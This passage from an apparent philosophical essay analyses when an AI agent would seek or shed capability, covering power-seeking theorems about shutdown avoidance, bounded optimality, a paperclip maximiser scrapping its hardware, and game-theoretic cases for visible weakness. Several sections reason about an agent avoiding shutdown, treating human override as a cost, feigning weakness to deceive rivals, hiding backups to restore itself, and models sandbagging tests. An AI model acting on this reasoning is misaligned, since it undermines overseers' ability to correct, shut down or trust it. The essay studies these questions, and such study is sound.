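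Later work gives larger majorities. On this map, the agent can stay forever in four places: two on the right, one on the left, and shutdown. If it cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown can be the best of the four in at most a quarter of the rearrangements. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that in a toy environment of this kind, at least three-quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

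These results concern what an agent can do when its intelligence is held fixed. Turner and colleagues use optimal behaviour as a stand-in for high intelligence, so every agent in the model already chooses perfectly. An agent that halved its reasoning power might no longer choose perfectly, in which case the theorem wouldn't cover it. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned behaviour, which need not be optimal. But even if an agent that reasons imperfectly tends to keep its options open, it doesn't follow that it would choose to reason better.

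Counting states also produces odd results. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless internal things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. A defender could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognise Dreamland's states as much alike. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but points out that it gives up the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. By that same method, most reward functions will seem to favour self-limitation if we describe a weakened machine's idle states in enough detail.

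### A larger set of possible results

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a more general argument that depends less on how we count. He defines an agent's power by the *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One position gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. He then draws goals at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no particular goal, and excludes agents that don't care what happens. An agent with a randomly drawn goal, choosing between two such positions, is more likely to choose the one with more power.

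The skill that raises the number of possible results from two to three illustrates the difference from Gallow's model. Suppose Sia cares only about the result and never likes two results equally. A third of the time, the extra result is her favourite, so she keeps the skill. Otherwise she is indifferent, because she can get her favourite with or without the skill. If she tosses a coin when indifferent, she keeps the skill two-thirds of the time overall.

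This is only slightly more than the 60 per cent in the grand world version, but the remaining cases are quite different. In the grand world version, Sia prefers to give up the skill in the other 40 per cent of cases because something about giving it up appeals to her. In Tarsney's version, no goal makes giving it up better than keeping it. The two models therefore differ on whether an agent's goal might concern its own acts and abilities. The fifth condition of the standard argument for capability excludes such goals by requiring that the agent's goal be indifferent to its own capability. Tarsney allows that an agent might dislike seeking power as such, but suggests that if we know nothing about its goals, it is just as likely to be attracted to seeking power. The tendency to seek power may therefore survive, but we can't be certain what any one agent will do.

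Gallow objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. An ability that an agent can gain without giving anything up is never a disadvantage, but the same is true of free birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his first proofs are elementary, but he uses them to argue that agents would take risks to gain resources. If some resources, such as money or energy, improve an agent's chances whatever its goal, then an agent that cares about outcomes at all would take some small risk to get more of them. This partly supports the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit, though the risk an agent would accept might be tiny.

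Of these results, Tarsney's comes closest to addressing intelligence. He treats some cognitive improvements as ways to get more information from evidence the agent already has. As in Good's proof, the agent can ignore what it learns, so it loses none of its lotteries. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealised. It also requires the agent to be certain that its goal won't change and that it will keep maximising expected utility, which are both conditions of the standard argument.

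Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster does better in the first position, because it can rule out the disaster, which would have a 1/6 chance of happening in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome does better in the second position, where it has a 1/2 chance of getting it instead of 1/3.

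An AI that gave up some planning ability in return for a partner's help would face a choice like this, since it would lose some possible results and gain others. Without knowing more about its goals, we couldn't say which position was more powerful in a sense that would predict its choice. Tarsney expects his results to be most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome almost certainly. We might learn little from them about a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

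### Better than which alternative?

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an act to promote a goal. An obvious answer is that the act makes success more likely, but this requires a baseline for comparison. If the baseline is doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who will be hired only if he leaves the committee alone. Sharadin finds counterexamples to other fixed baselines too.

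His preferred solution is to name the alternative each time. An academic might have a 95 per cent chance of a permanent post if he publishes regularly, 75 per cent if he publishes now and then, and 0.1 per cent if he never publishes. Publishing now and then promotes his goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Sharadin concludes that the claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete. He also thinks that any general reasons of this kind are probably very weak.

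This objection doesn't apply to the comparison between a stronger and a weaker successor, which already includes a specific alternative. But the comparison doesn't show that an agent will improve itself, since hiring an expert might be better still.

### Goals that come from training

All the results that assume goals are drawn at random face the objection that nobody builds an AI that way. Gallow raises this objection and grants the assumption only for the sake of argument. He thinks a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of the other things it could want.

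Thorstad argues against Turner and colleagues that even if most rearrangements of an AI's values favour avoiding shutdown, we can infer little from this about the values it will get from training. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives an agent who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. He also wouldn't have been more likely to become a criminal if there had been more crimes to choose from.

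*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that large language models are unlikely to have one arbitrary goal to which everything else is a means. They get most of their values from the people whose writing they learn from, and those people value many different things.

This objection weakens both sides. If training makes some goals far more likely than others, we can't rely on the majority that Turner and colleagues find in favour of open options, or on Gallow's 25 per cent minimum for self-weakening. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AIs will be random, and says that, for all he has shown, those AIs might predictably be averse to seeking power.

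One reply to Gallow does not rely on random goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) derives from premises about an agent's persistence that humans' power to override the agent is a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal. The paper acknowledges that the size of this disadvantage is an open question, and an agent would need to know the size to weigh it against the benefits of accepting human control.

### What a general presumption can rest on

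We can base a general presumption in favour of capability on a comparison between a stronger and a weaker successor, made separately for each goal. When all five of the comparison's conditions hold, no goal gives an agent a reason to choose the weaker successor. We shouldn't base the presumption on how many goals favour capability, because that count depends on how we describe the outcomes and which goals we expect agents to have.

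To show that an agent would *seek* more capability, we also need to know how much further an upgrade could advance its goal, what resources and risks the upgrade would involve, and what the agent could do instead. These facts about its situation may strongly favour an upgrade for a paperclip maximiser that could reach the whole universe, and count against one for a machine delivering milk.

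## When does intelligence cost more than it is worth?

Bostrom notes that an agent might prefer less intelligence and knowledge because they take time and effort to acquire, and storage and processing afterwards. An agent can't recover effort it has already spent, so of these, only the ongoing storage and processing give it a reason to discard intelligence or knowledge it already has.

The standard argument for capability assumed that maintaining an ability takes no resources. If it does, the agent has to weigh those resources against what it expects to lose without the ability.

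Information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing, as Bostrom notes, so an agent should delete it if storing it uses any resources. If the information might matter, the agent has to compare its expected value with the value of the storage. Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a map of an old mine. The map takes up storage worth 100 paperclips a year, and each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will save 50 million paperclips. Its expected value is only 50 paperclips a year, so the maximiser should delete it.

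Bostrom applies the same reasoning to an agent's goals. If part of a utility function takes a lot of memory or computing power to store or process, and the agent will probably never face a situation where that part makes a difference, the agent has a reason to delete it. This would simplify its final goal without making it less capable.

Reliable advice can also make an agent's own knowledge redundant. Bostrom says only that a well-advised agent may be indifferent to having intelligence of its own, but if storing knowledge uses resources, such an agent has a reason to delete it. For instance, the maximiser that spends electricity worth 2 million paperclips on storing its knowledge of metallurgy might get the same answers from an outside expert for 300,000. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the expert will become unavailable, at a loss of 10 million paperclips, relying on the expert has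 an expected cost of 800,000, and the maximiser should delete its files. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected cost is 2.3 million, and it should keep them. The maximiser also needs to keep enough skill to ask the right questions and notice bad answers.

### The sea squirt's brain

Bostrom uses the sea squirt to illustrate the preference for less intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, because an animal that stays in one place has less need for complex information processing.

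Brains use a lot of energy. The human brain uses nine times as much as the average organ, according to the neuroscientist Rogier Mars in *The Fox, the Shrew, and You* (2026). But the adult sea squirt still has a brain, and it may be no smaller than the one it started with.

The larva's brain is very small. *The CNS connectome of a tadpole larva of Ciona intestinalis* (Ryan, Lu and Meinertzhagen, 2016) maps its central nervous system and reports 177 neurons. *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis* (Capitanio, Mercurio and colleagues, 2026) confirms that most of these neurons disappear when the larva becomes an adult. However, a few survive, and some of the larva's other nerve-tissue cells turn into neurons and help form a new adult nervous system.

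Bostrom identifies the part that the animal digests as its cerebral ganglion, which seems to be a mistake. Zeng, Gyoja and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial transcriptomics of Ciona adult brains reveals functional zonalization*, describe the cerebral ganglion as one of the two main structures of the *adult* brain, which grows during metamorphosis from cells in the larval brain. NeuroDojo's *Sea squirt myths busted* (2008) quotes a review by the biologists Mackie and Burighel, who found adult brains to be "an order of magnitude larger" than those of larvae. Mars explains that the adult brain controls how fast the animal pumps water through its body and increases the flow when the water contains little food.

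The sea squirt replaces a tiny brain that suits a swimmer with a larger one that suits a filter feeder. It loses some abilities, since an adult can't swim to a better rock. But it is a poor example of an agent that prefers less intelligence overall, and the change came from natural selection, not from any choice by the larva. A closer parallel would be a maximiser that has finished looking for ore and replaces its prospecting software with a larger program for running a factory.

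### When thinking takes too long

Reasoning takes time even when storage is plentiful. Good's proof about observing before acting covered only observations that use no resources. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* recounts that Good later, in 1971, distinguished perfect rationality from "type II" rationality, which maximises expected utility after allowing for the resources that deliberation uses.

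The *value of computation* expresses this for a single piece of reasoning. Let $a_0$ be the act the agent would choose now and $a_c$ the act it would choose after carrying out computation $c$. Then

$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}[U(a_c)] - \mathbb{E}[U(a_0)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

The agent should carry out the computation only if this value is positive. In the earlier example, a free test raised the maximiser's expected result from 50, the result of taking the safe act at once, to 70. Suppose the test is instead a long simulation on the maximiser's own computers. If the simulation uses computing time worth 5, the value of running it is 70 − 50 − 5 = 15, so the maximiser should run it. If the computing time is worth 25, the value falls to −5, and the maximiser should take the safe act immediately.

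An agent can't calculate the value of every computation before doing it, because calculating that value is also a computation. The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a method for doing some of this reasoning in advance, so that a program can quickly estimate how each computation would affect what it intends to do. Russell and Subramanian accept that such methods help but see no reason to suppose they are optimal, and they warn that deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem.

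They propose judging whole programs instead of individual decisions. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that the same machine could run would do better on average in the environments it will face:

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of possible environments, each with a probability, and $V$ is the program's expected utility. The definition accounts for the time a program spends computing, because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. A chess program that searches every line to the end of the game would find the right move, but it would lose on time in a tournament. Russell and Subramanian say the search might take $10^{50}$ times too long.

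They then work out the best program for a simple machine that has several decision procedures to choose from. Procedure $i$ takes time $t_i$ and recommends an act of expected quality $q_i$. If there is a known deadline, the machine should run the best procedure that finishes in time. If each unit of delay reduces the act's value by $c$, it should run the procedure with the highest $q_i - c\,t_i$. A careful planner might take ten hours to find a plan worth 100,000 paperclips, while a hasty one takes two hours to find a plan worth 90,000. If each hour of delay loses 2,000 paperclips, the careful planner nets 80,000 and the hasty one nets 86,000.

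An uncertain deadline can make the best procedure useless. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures: one of quality 0.2 that takes 2 seconds, one of quality 0.5 that takes 5, and one of quality 0.7 that takes 7. The deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. Running only the slowest procedure gives the machine a 30 per cent chance of finishing, for an expected quality of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running only the middle one gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running all three from fastest to slowest also gives 0.25, but the slowest adds nothing because it would not finish until the fourteenth second. No other order or combination does better than 0.25. The machine could therefore delete its best procedure without lowering its expected quality, as long as its deadlines stayed this short.

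Diminishing returns have a similar effect. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that reads addresses with neural networks, assuming that a network running for $t$ seconds is right with probability $1 - e^{-0.9t}$. It is about 83 per cent accurate after two seconds and about 99 per cent after five, so more time adds very little. When letters arrived only a few seconds apart, running a few short networks worked better than a single longer one.

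None of this gives the agent a reason to get rid of its hardware. A bounded-optimal program is the best program for a given machine. If a larger machine can run all the same programs just as fast, its best program is at least as good as the smaller machine's. An agent that leaves its slow procedure unused hasn't lost any capability either, because it can run the procedure whenever it has more time. An agent gains by shrinking only if the resources that support its intelligence are worth more to it in some other use.

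### A paperclip maximiser near the end of its work

A computer is made of matter, and a paperclip maximiser could turn that matter into paperclips. Suppose it has $H$ tonnes of computing hardware and $R$ tonnes of other matter. If it keeps $h$ tonnes of hardware, it can convert the share $h/(h+1)$ of the other matter into paperclips. One tonne of hardware is enough to convert half of it, and nine tonnes are enough for 90 per cent. The maximiser turns the remaining hardware directly into paperclips. Its total output, in tonnes, is

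$$R\,\frac{h}{h+1} + (H - h)$$

Keeping one more tonne of hardware reduces output by a tonne. It also lets the maximiser convert about $R/(h+1)^2$ more tonnes of other matter. The maximiser should keep adding hardware until these two amounts are equal, which happens when $(h+1)^2 = R$, or

$$h = \sqrt{R} - 1$$

If this is negative, the maximiser should keep nothing, and if it exceeds $H$, it should keep everything. With $H = 100$, the results are:

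| Other matter (tonnes) | Hardware kept | Output from other matter | Output from hardware | Total output | Total if it kept all 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99 | 9,900 | 1 | 9,901 | 9,900.99 |
| 100 | 9 | 90 | 91 | 181 | 99.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.99 |

When there is plenty of other matter to convert, the maximiser gains almost nothing by scrapping the hardware it thinks with. With 100 tonnes of other matter left, it nearly doubles its output by scrapping most of that hardware. With one tonne left, it does best to scrap all of the hardware and leave the last tonne unconverted.

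These three cases resemble the same machine at different stages of its work. An agent that cares only about paperclips has less use for intelligence as it runs out of things to do with it, while the matter in its computers could still become just as many paperclips. The formula describes only a single decision, so a machine that could shrink gradually would need a model that included time. The formula also assumes that turning hardware into paperclips takes no thought. In practice, a simple press would have to be left running to convert the last computer.

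The exact numbers depend on the share $h/(h+1)$, which is only a guess about diminishing returns. Suppose the maximiser could instead convert the share $1 - e^{-h}$, the same kind of curve as the mail sorter's accuracy. The best amount of hardware would then be the natural logarithm of $R$, so the maximiser would still shrink as its work ran out, from about 9.2 tonnes for 10,000 tonnes of matter to 4.6 for 100 and none for one.

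By the same formula, the maximiser would benefit from growth at the start of its work. If $R$ is a million tonnes, the best $h$ is 999 tonnes, but the maximiser has only 100, so it would gain by turning some of the other matter into computers. A maximiser that could reach other galaxies would be in this position for a very long time. Bostrom expects such an agent to keep expanding until the accelerating expansion of the universe puts the remaining matter out of reach.

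### Threats and doubts

The job may not be done once the conversion is complete, because something could still destroy the paperclips. Bostrom mentions backup systems and perimeter defences as uses for extra resources, and something would have to run those defences.

We can add this to the example. Suppose the maximiser already has $D$ tonnes of finished paperclips, and there is a probability $p$ that it will lose all of them if it leaves them unguarded. Keeping $h$ tonnes of hardware reduces that probability to $p/(h+1)$. If we ignore any danger to the new paperclips, the best amount of hardware becomes

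$$h = \sqrt{R + pD} - 1$$

With one tonne of matter left to convert and no threat, the maximiser kept no hardware. If it also has 9,900 tonnes of finished paperclips and a 1 per cent chance of losing them, $pD$ is 99 and it keeps 9 tonnes of hardware. This small risk to a large stockpile therefore has the same effect as another 99 tonnes of matter to convert.

Uncertainty about how much work remains has a similar effect. Suppose the maximiser is 99 per cent sure that only one tonne of matter is left, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 tonnes. It must decide now and can't rebuild its hardware later. Output rises in proportion to $R$, so it can use the average, about 101 tonnes, and again keeps about 9 tonnes of hardware. If it could find out the true amount first, it would usually do better to wait.

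A maximiser can also doubt whether it has succeeded. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that all 32 met the specification. Each check would be worth much less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

This gives the agent with the modest goal a stronger reason to stay intelligent than the open-ended maximiser has. The modest agent has no use for a thirty-third paperclip, so it gains nothing by melting down its computers. The maximiser can always use more paperclips, so it should stop checking once another check would protect fewer of them than it could make from the hardware.

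An agent with no serious rivals, which Bostrom calls a *singleton*, would have fewer outside threats to guard against and would not need to develop technology to keep up in an arms race. Bostrom lists several reasons why even a superintelligent singleton might not develop a technology. It might foresee no use for the technology, or find that developing it would take too many resources, especially if it cared little about the distant future. It might also have a final goal that ruled the technology out, or have committed earlier not to develop it.

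Bostrom suggests that a world government might also avoid technologies that would help rebels, or that would make weapons of mass destruction easy to produce if the government ever broke apart. A singleton that feared its own collapse would have the same reason to limit itself by destroying dangerous technology it already had, since someone else might end up using it.

### Efficient, but still less capable

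Someone could object that the paperclip maximiser is moving matter to where it will produce the most paperclips, not making itself worse. We wouldn't say that a company had made itself worse by selling a machine it no longer needed.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the smaller system can do. It succeeds if, for example, the maximiser discovers how to build a 9-tonne computer that matches its 100-tonne computer at every task, because switching would free 91 tonnes of matter without losing any capability.

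But the 9-tonne computer in the example does its job worse than the full 100-tonne computer would. With 100 tonnes of other matter available, it converts 90 tonnes, while the full computer would have converted about 99. The maximiser accepts this loss because it can make another 91 tonnes of paperclips from the hardware it gives up. Giving up the hardware is efficient, but it still leaves the maximiser less capable.

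A narrow system can be less capable than a general one even if output stays the same. Suppose the maximiser replaces its general planner with a small program that can only bend wire. If bending wire is the only work left, the program may make just as many paperclips. It would still be less capable by our measure, because it would do worse in most other situations. That loss would matter if a machine broke down in a way the program couldn't handle.

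The objection does show that the maximiser benefits from the freed matter, not from being less intelligent. It would keep all its intelligence if that intelligence took up no matter and used no power. Freeing such resources can therefore justify self-limitation only while the agent has no way to free them with a smaller sacrifice, such as compressing its files.

People already make similar trades with AI systems. Developers offer smaller language models that are cheaper and faster to run than their largest ones. A business that only needs to sort customer emails may find that a small model does this just as well, even though it would be worse at writing a legal brief. Programs built around a large model can also pass routine steps to narrower *subagents* that each handle one kind of task.

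These are weak evidence about self-limitation, because people usually choose the smaller model, and a large model that delegates a step normally keeps running and gains a tool, like the maximiser with its wire-sorting helper. The agent in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) is closer to self-limitation because it rewrites its own code. Such an agent could have reason to make itself simpler if its score included the price of each run as well as the quality of the results.

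To limit itself by delegating, an agent would have to hand over the work and then shut down. Suppose the maximiser's general planner uses electricity worth 1,000 paperclips a day and a simple controller for the press uses 10, so switching to the controller saves 990 a day. The planner's only remaining advantage is that it can clear a jam that happens, on average, once every hundred days. If each jam would otherwise lose 50,000 paperclips, the planner prevents an average loss of 500 a day, and the maximiser should switch it off. If each jam would lose 200,000, the planner prevents an average loss of 2,000 a day, and the maximiser should leave it running.

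## Can it pay to be weaker when others are watching?

Customers, rivals and enemies often try to find out what someone can do before deciding how to treat him, and they sometimes treat him better for being able to do less. The standard argument for capability assumes instead that others will act the same whatever an agent can do.

The economist Schelling gave the classic account of how this happens in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He denied that intelligence, money and physical strength always help a negotiator. He wrote that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength", because someone who can't give way may force the other side to do so.

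One of his examples is a man buying a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows this, she has no reason to believe him when he says he will pay no more than $16,000. So he makes a binding bet with a third person that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Buying the house at $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has made a *commitment*, a step that fixes his later behaviour in order to change someone else's choice. By giving up the option of paying more, he saves as much as $4,000.

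*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man who temporarily gives up his reason to protect his family. A robber threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. If the man opens it, the robber will probably kill the whole family anyway so that nobody can identify him. If the man refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he is serious. So the man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer affect him, and the robber can only flee.

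Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". It is rational for the man to drink the drug, although what he does under its influence is still irrational. Drinking it is also the right choice under the rule for choosing among modifications, since he judges the drug by what he cares about before he drinks it. He might harm himself or his children while drugged, but he has no gun, so this risk is small compared with the risk from the robber.

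### A driver who can't swerve

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each must either swerve or go straight. Suppose the outcomes have these values, with the first driver's listed first:

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does best to go straight if the other swerves, and to swerve if the other goes straight. If they are evenly matched, neither has a reason to be the one who gives way. In one stable outcome, each swerves at random half the time. All four results are then equally likely, and each driver can expect (3 + 1 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2.

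Now suppose the first driver throws her steering wheel out of the window while the second watches. He can swerve and get 1, or go straight and get 0. He swerves, and she gets 4, twice what she could expect when she was still able to swerve.

This doesn't contradict the proof that extra options can't hurt, because a driver who still has her steering wheel is missing the option that leads to a payoff of 4, which is to go straight while the other driver knows she is unable to swerve.

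Throwing out the wheel helps the first driver only if the second driver sees it before he commits himself. If he doesn't notice, he will still swerve only half the time, and she will get 4 × 0.5 = 2 on average, the same as before. If he has already thrown out his own wheel, she will get 0 instead of the 1 she could have had by swerving. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit first.

### Can general weakness do the same job?

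A driver who throws away the steering wheel in a game of chicken can still reason as well as before. Cases where an agent gains by losing general intelligence are harder to find, because that loss affects everything else the agent does.

Schelling gave a few examples of how visible weakness can be an advantage. A man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A threat of mutual destruction can't deter an adversary who is too unintelligent to understand it. A government that can't collect taxes may receive aid that other countries would refuse to a more competent one.

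The same thing could happen in chicken if the first driver keeps her wheel but makes herself too slow to react to an oncoming car. If the second driver knows this, he swerves, and she gets 4 instead of 2. But she will be slow on every later drive too, and if that loses her 0.1 each time, her gain will be gone after twenty drives. She would do better to throw out the wheel and fit a new one afterwards.

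Becoming weaker in general makes more sense when the problem is an agent's cleverness, because giving up any single action wouldn't solve it. Game theorists have found a precise example.

### Machines too simple to cheat

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

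Playing repeatedly can help, because a player can punish a defection in later rounds. But suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly 100 rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in round 100, so both will defect then. Since they will defect in round 100 whatever happens, neither has anything to lose by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning applies back to round 1. Two players with unlimited reasoning power therefore get 100 points each, when they could have had 300 by cooperating.

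*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Abraham Neyman, 1985) shows that players can sustain cooperation if the complexity of their strategies is limited. Neyman modelled each player as a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states. Its present state determines its move, and that state and the other player's move determine its next state. For example, a machine with two states can cooperate until the other player defects, and defect from then on.

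A machine needs at least 100 states to cooperate with a cooperative partner for 99 rounds and then defect in the last. Its partner does the same thing every round, so the machine can count rounds only by entering a new state each time. With fewer states, a machine that has cooperated for 99 rounds will be back in one of its earlier states in round 100, so it will cooperate again.

A player can gain from this limitation even if its partner has no such limit. Suppose one player can use at most 50 states and chooses the two-state machine that punishes any defection forever. Its unlimited partner does best to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, which earns the partner 301 points and the limited player 297. The limited player would do better to defect first near the end, but with 50 states it would have to defect by round 50. If the partner then defected for the rest of the game, the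 limited player would finish with at most 201. Neither player can therefore gain by changing its strategy, and the limited player gets nearly three times what it would if its own reasoning were unlimited too.

Neyman's theorem also covers much larger machines, as Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, explains. Take any whole number $k$ and a sufficiently long game of $T$ rounds. If each machine's permitted number of states lies between

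$$T^{1/k} \quad \text{and} \quad T^{k},$$

then there is an equilibrium in which the average payoff per round is within $1/k$ of full cooperation. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy alone. If 1,000 rounds are enough for the theorem to apply with $k = 3$, the limit could be anywhere from ten states to a billion. Many of these machines could count to 1,000, so the simple argument about running out of states doesn't cover them. In Neyman's equilibrium, the players choose their machines at random.

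"Small" is therefore relative to the length of the game. The cooperative result disappears once every machine's size limit is exponential in the number of rounds, with a large enough exponent. *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* extends the theorem to cases where only one of the two machines is limited in this way, so an agent might make cooperation possible by limiting only itself.

Limiting the machines' size wouldn't guarantee cooperation, though, because two machines that always defect are also in equilibrium, whatever their size. The theorem also takes the limits as given and assumes that both players know them. An agent that shrank itself to cooperate would have to convince its partner that it had done so, and it would be left unable to count to 100.

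A simple player can sometimes get more than its fair share. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet study a repeated game between a finite automaton and an opponent with unlimited reasoning. They show that the stronger player has a strategy that is best whichever machine it faces, and that the weaker player can sometimes exploit this to "blackmail" the stronger one. Repeated chicken shows how this might work. If the weaker player is a machine that always goes straight, then once the stronger player has worked this out, its best reply is to swerve in every round.

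Gilboa and Samet also find that this advantage disappears in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. The stronger player can then hold the machine to the amount it could have guaranteed itself against any opponent. Neyman gives the example of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A large enough opponent can eventually win every round against a machine of any given size. The opponent may need exponentially more states, so a machine that is only somewhat smaller loses little in the long run, but it gains nothing from being smaller. This kind of weakness is worth considering only when an agent and the other side could both gain by avoiding a conflict.

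### When strength invites attack

Rivals might attack an agent because they fear what it could do. Suppose a strong agent would achieve its goal with probability 0.9 if its rivals left it alone, but they attack half the time, and an attack always ruins its plans. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A weaker version would succeed with probability 0.6 if left alone. If rivals could verify that it was weaker and attacked it only 5 per cent of the time, its chance would be 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, so the agent should weaken itself.

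Modest changes to these invented figures reverse the result. If rivals attacked the strong agent only a third of the time, its chance of success would be 0.6, and it should stay strong. The same would be true if they attacked half the time but the agent survived a third of the attacks.

The example also assumes that the rivals attack out of fear. Rivals who wanted the agent's factories would prefer a weak target. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an attacker that destroys a castle it knows is weak but leaves alone one it knows is strong. If such rivals raised the weaker agent's chance of being attacked to 30 per cent, its chance of success would fall to 0.42, and it would have done better to stay strong, even though the strong agent faces more attacks.

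Bostrom allows for cases like these, in which an agent prefers less intelligence or knowledge because of its strategic commitments, the signals it sends, or what others want it to be like. He thinks such considerations often matter more to humans than simple gains in cognition. But he doesn't estimate how often they would outweigh the benefits of intelligence for an AI, and the figures above suggest that this depends heavily on the AI's neighbours.

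### Why not just pretend?

Suppose the strong agent in the example only pretended to be weak. If its rivals believed the pretence, they would attack 5 per cent of the time, and the agent would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, far better than the 0.57 it could get by really weakening itself.

Pretending is risky, however. Suppose the rivals see through the pretence with probability $d$, and always attack if they do. The agent's chance of success is then

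$$0.855 \times (1 - d)$$

This is greater than 0.57 when $d$ is less than one third. An agent that cared only about success would therefore feign weakness rather than weaken itself, unless its rivals were fairly good at detecting the pretense.

The rivals can work this out too. If they can't tell a weak agent from a strong one pretending to be weak, they have little reason to spare an agent for looking weak. Suppose they attack each weak-looking agent with probability 0.5. An agent that has really weakened itself then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, compared with 0.45 if it had openly stayed strong. Real weakness helps an agent only if rivals can check it, and the easier it is to check, the less an agent can gain by faking it.

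Parfit makes the same point about promises. If someone is known always to do what is best for himself, others will exclude him from agreements that depend on trust. This seems to give him reason to become trustworthy, though he might do even better by only *appearing* trustworthy and breaking his promises in secret. Parfit then supposes that everyone is transparent, perhaps because someone has invented cheap and accurate lie detectors. People could then no longer fake trustworthiness, so it would be rational for each of them to become trustworthy.

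Schelling observed that it is easier to prove something true than something false, which gives an agent that really is weaker an advantage over one that is pretending. A sick man can have a reputable doctor confirm his illness, and a poor man can show his audited accounts. A weakened AI could likewise invite its rivals to inspect it. The inspectors would need more than poor test results to rule out pretence, because researchers have already observed AI models deliberately underperforming in tests.

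Even a thorough inspection of a program can't show that no copy exists elsewhere. If the paperclip maximiser deletes its planning software in front of its rivals, they may suspect that it has a backup. They could be more confident if it dismantled the only computers large enough to run the software, since large computers are harder to hide than files.

Miller and colleagues discuss a similar trick with goals. An AI could hide a computer virus that would later restore its current goal, then change that goal to win others' trust. Once it had the new goal, it would want to keep it, so it would spend resources searching for the virus. A weakened paperclip maximiser would have no such motive to prevent its own restoration, because it would still want paperclips and would usually want its old abilities back. Its rivals would therefore have more reason to worry about a hidden backup of its abilities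 than about a hidden copy of an old goal.

### Partners who can read the code

Others can read a program's source code, so they can sometimes verify things about it that they couldn't verify about a person. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined *program equilibrium* for games in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing a move. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

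This makes cooperation possible even in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1.

That program is easy to check but brittle. It would defect against a program that did the same thing but had one extra space in its code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes two less brittle approaches. FairBot, a program from 2014, looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. In 2019, Oesterheld reached a similar result with programs that simulate their opponents instead of proving things about them.

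Both approaches require an opponent that can be analysed. The FairBot result covers programs written in a restricted logical language in which a computer can always determine whether a statement is provable. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* reports that in a 2013 tournament that allowed arbitrary programs, analysing code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. This suggests that an agent might gain by being simple enough for a partner to understand, though the tournament didn't test whether simpler programs won more cooperation.

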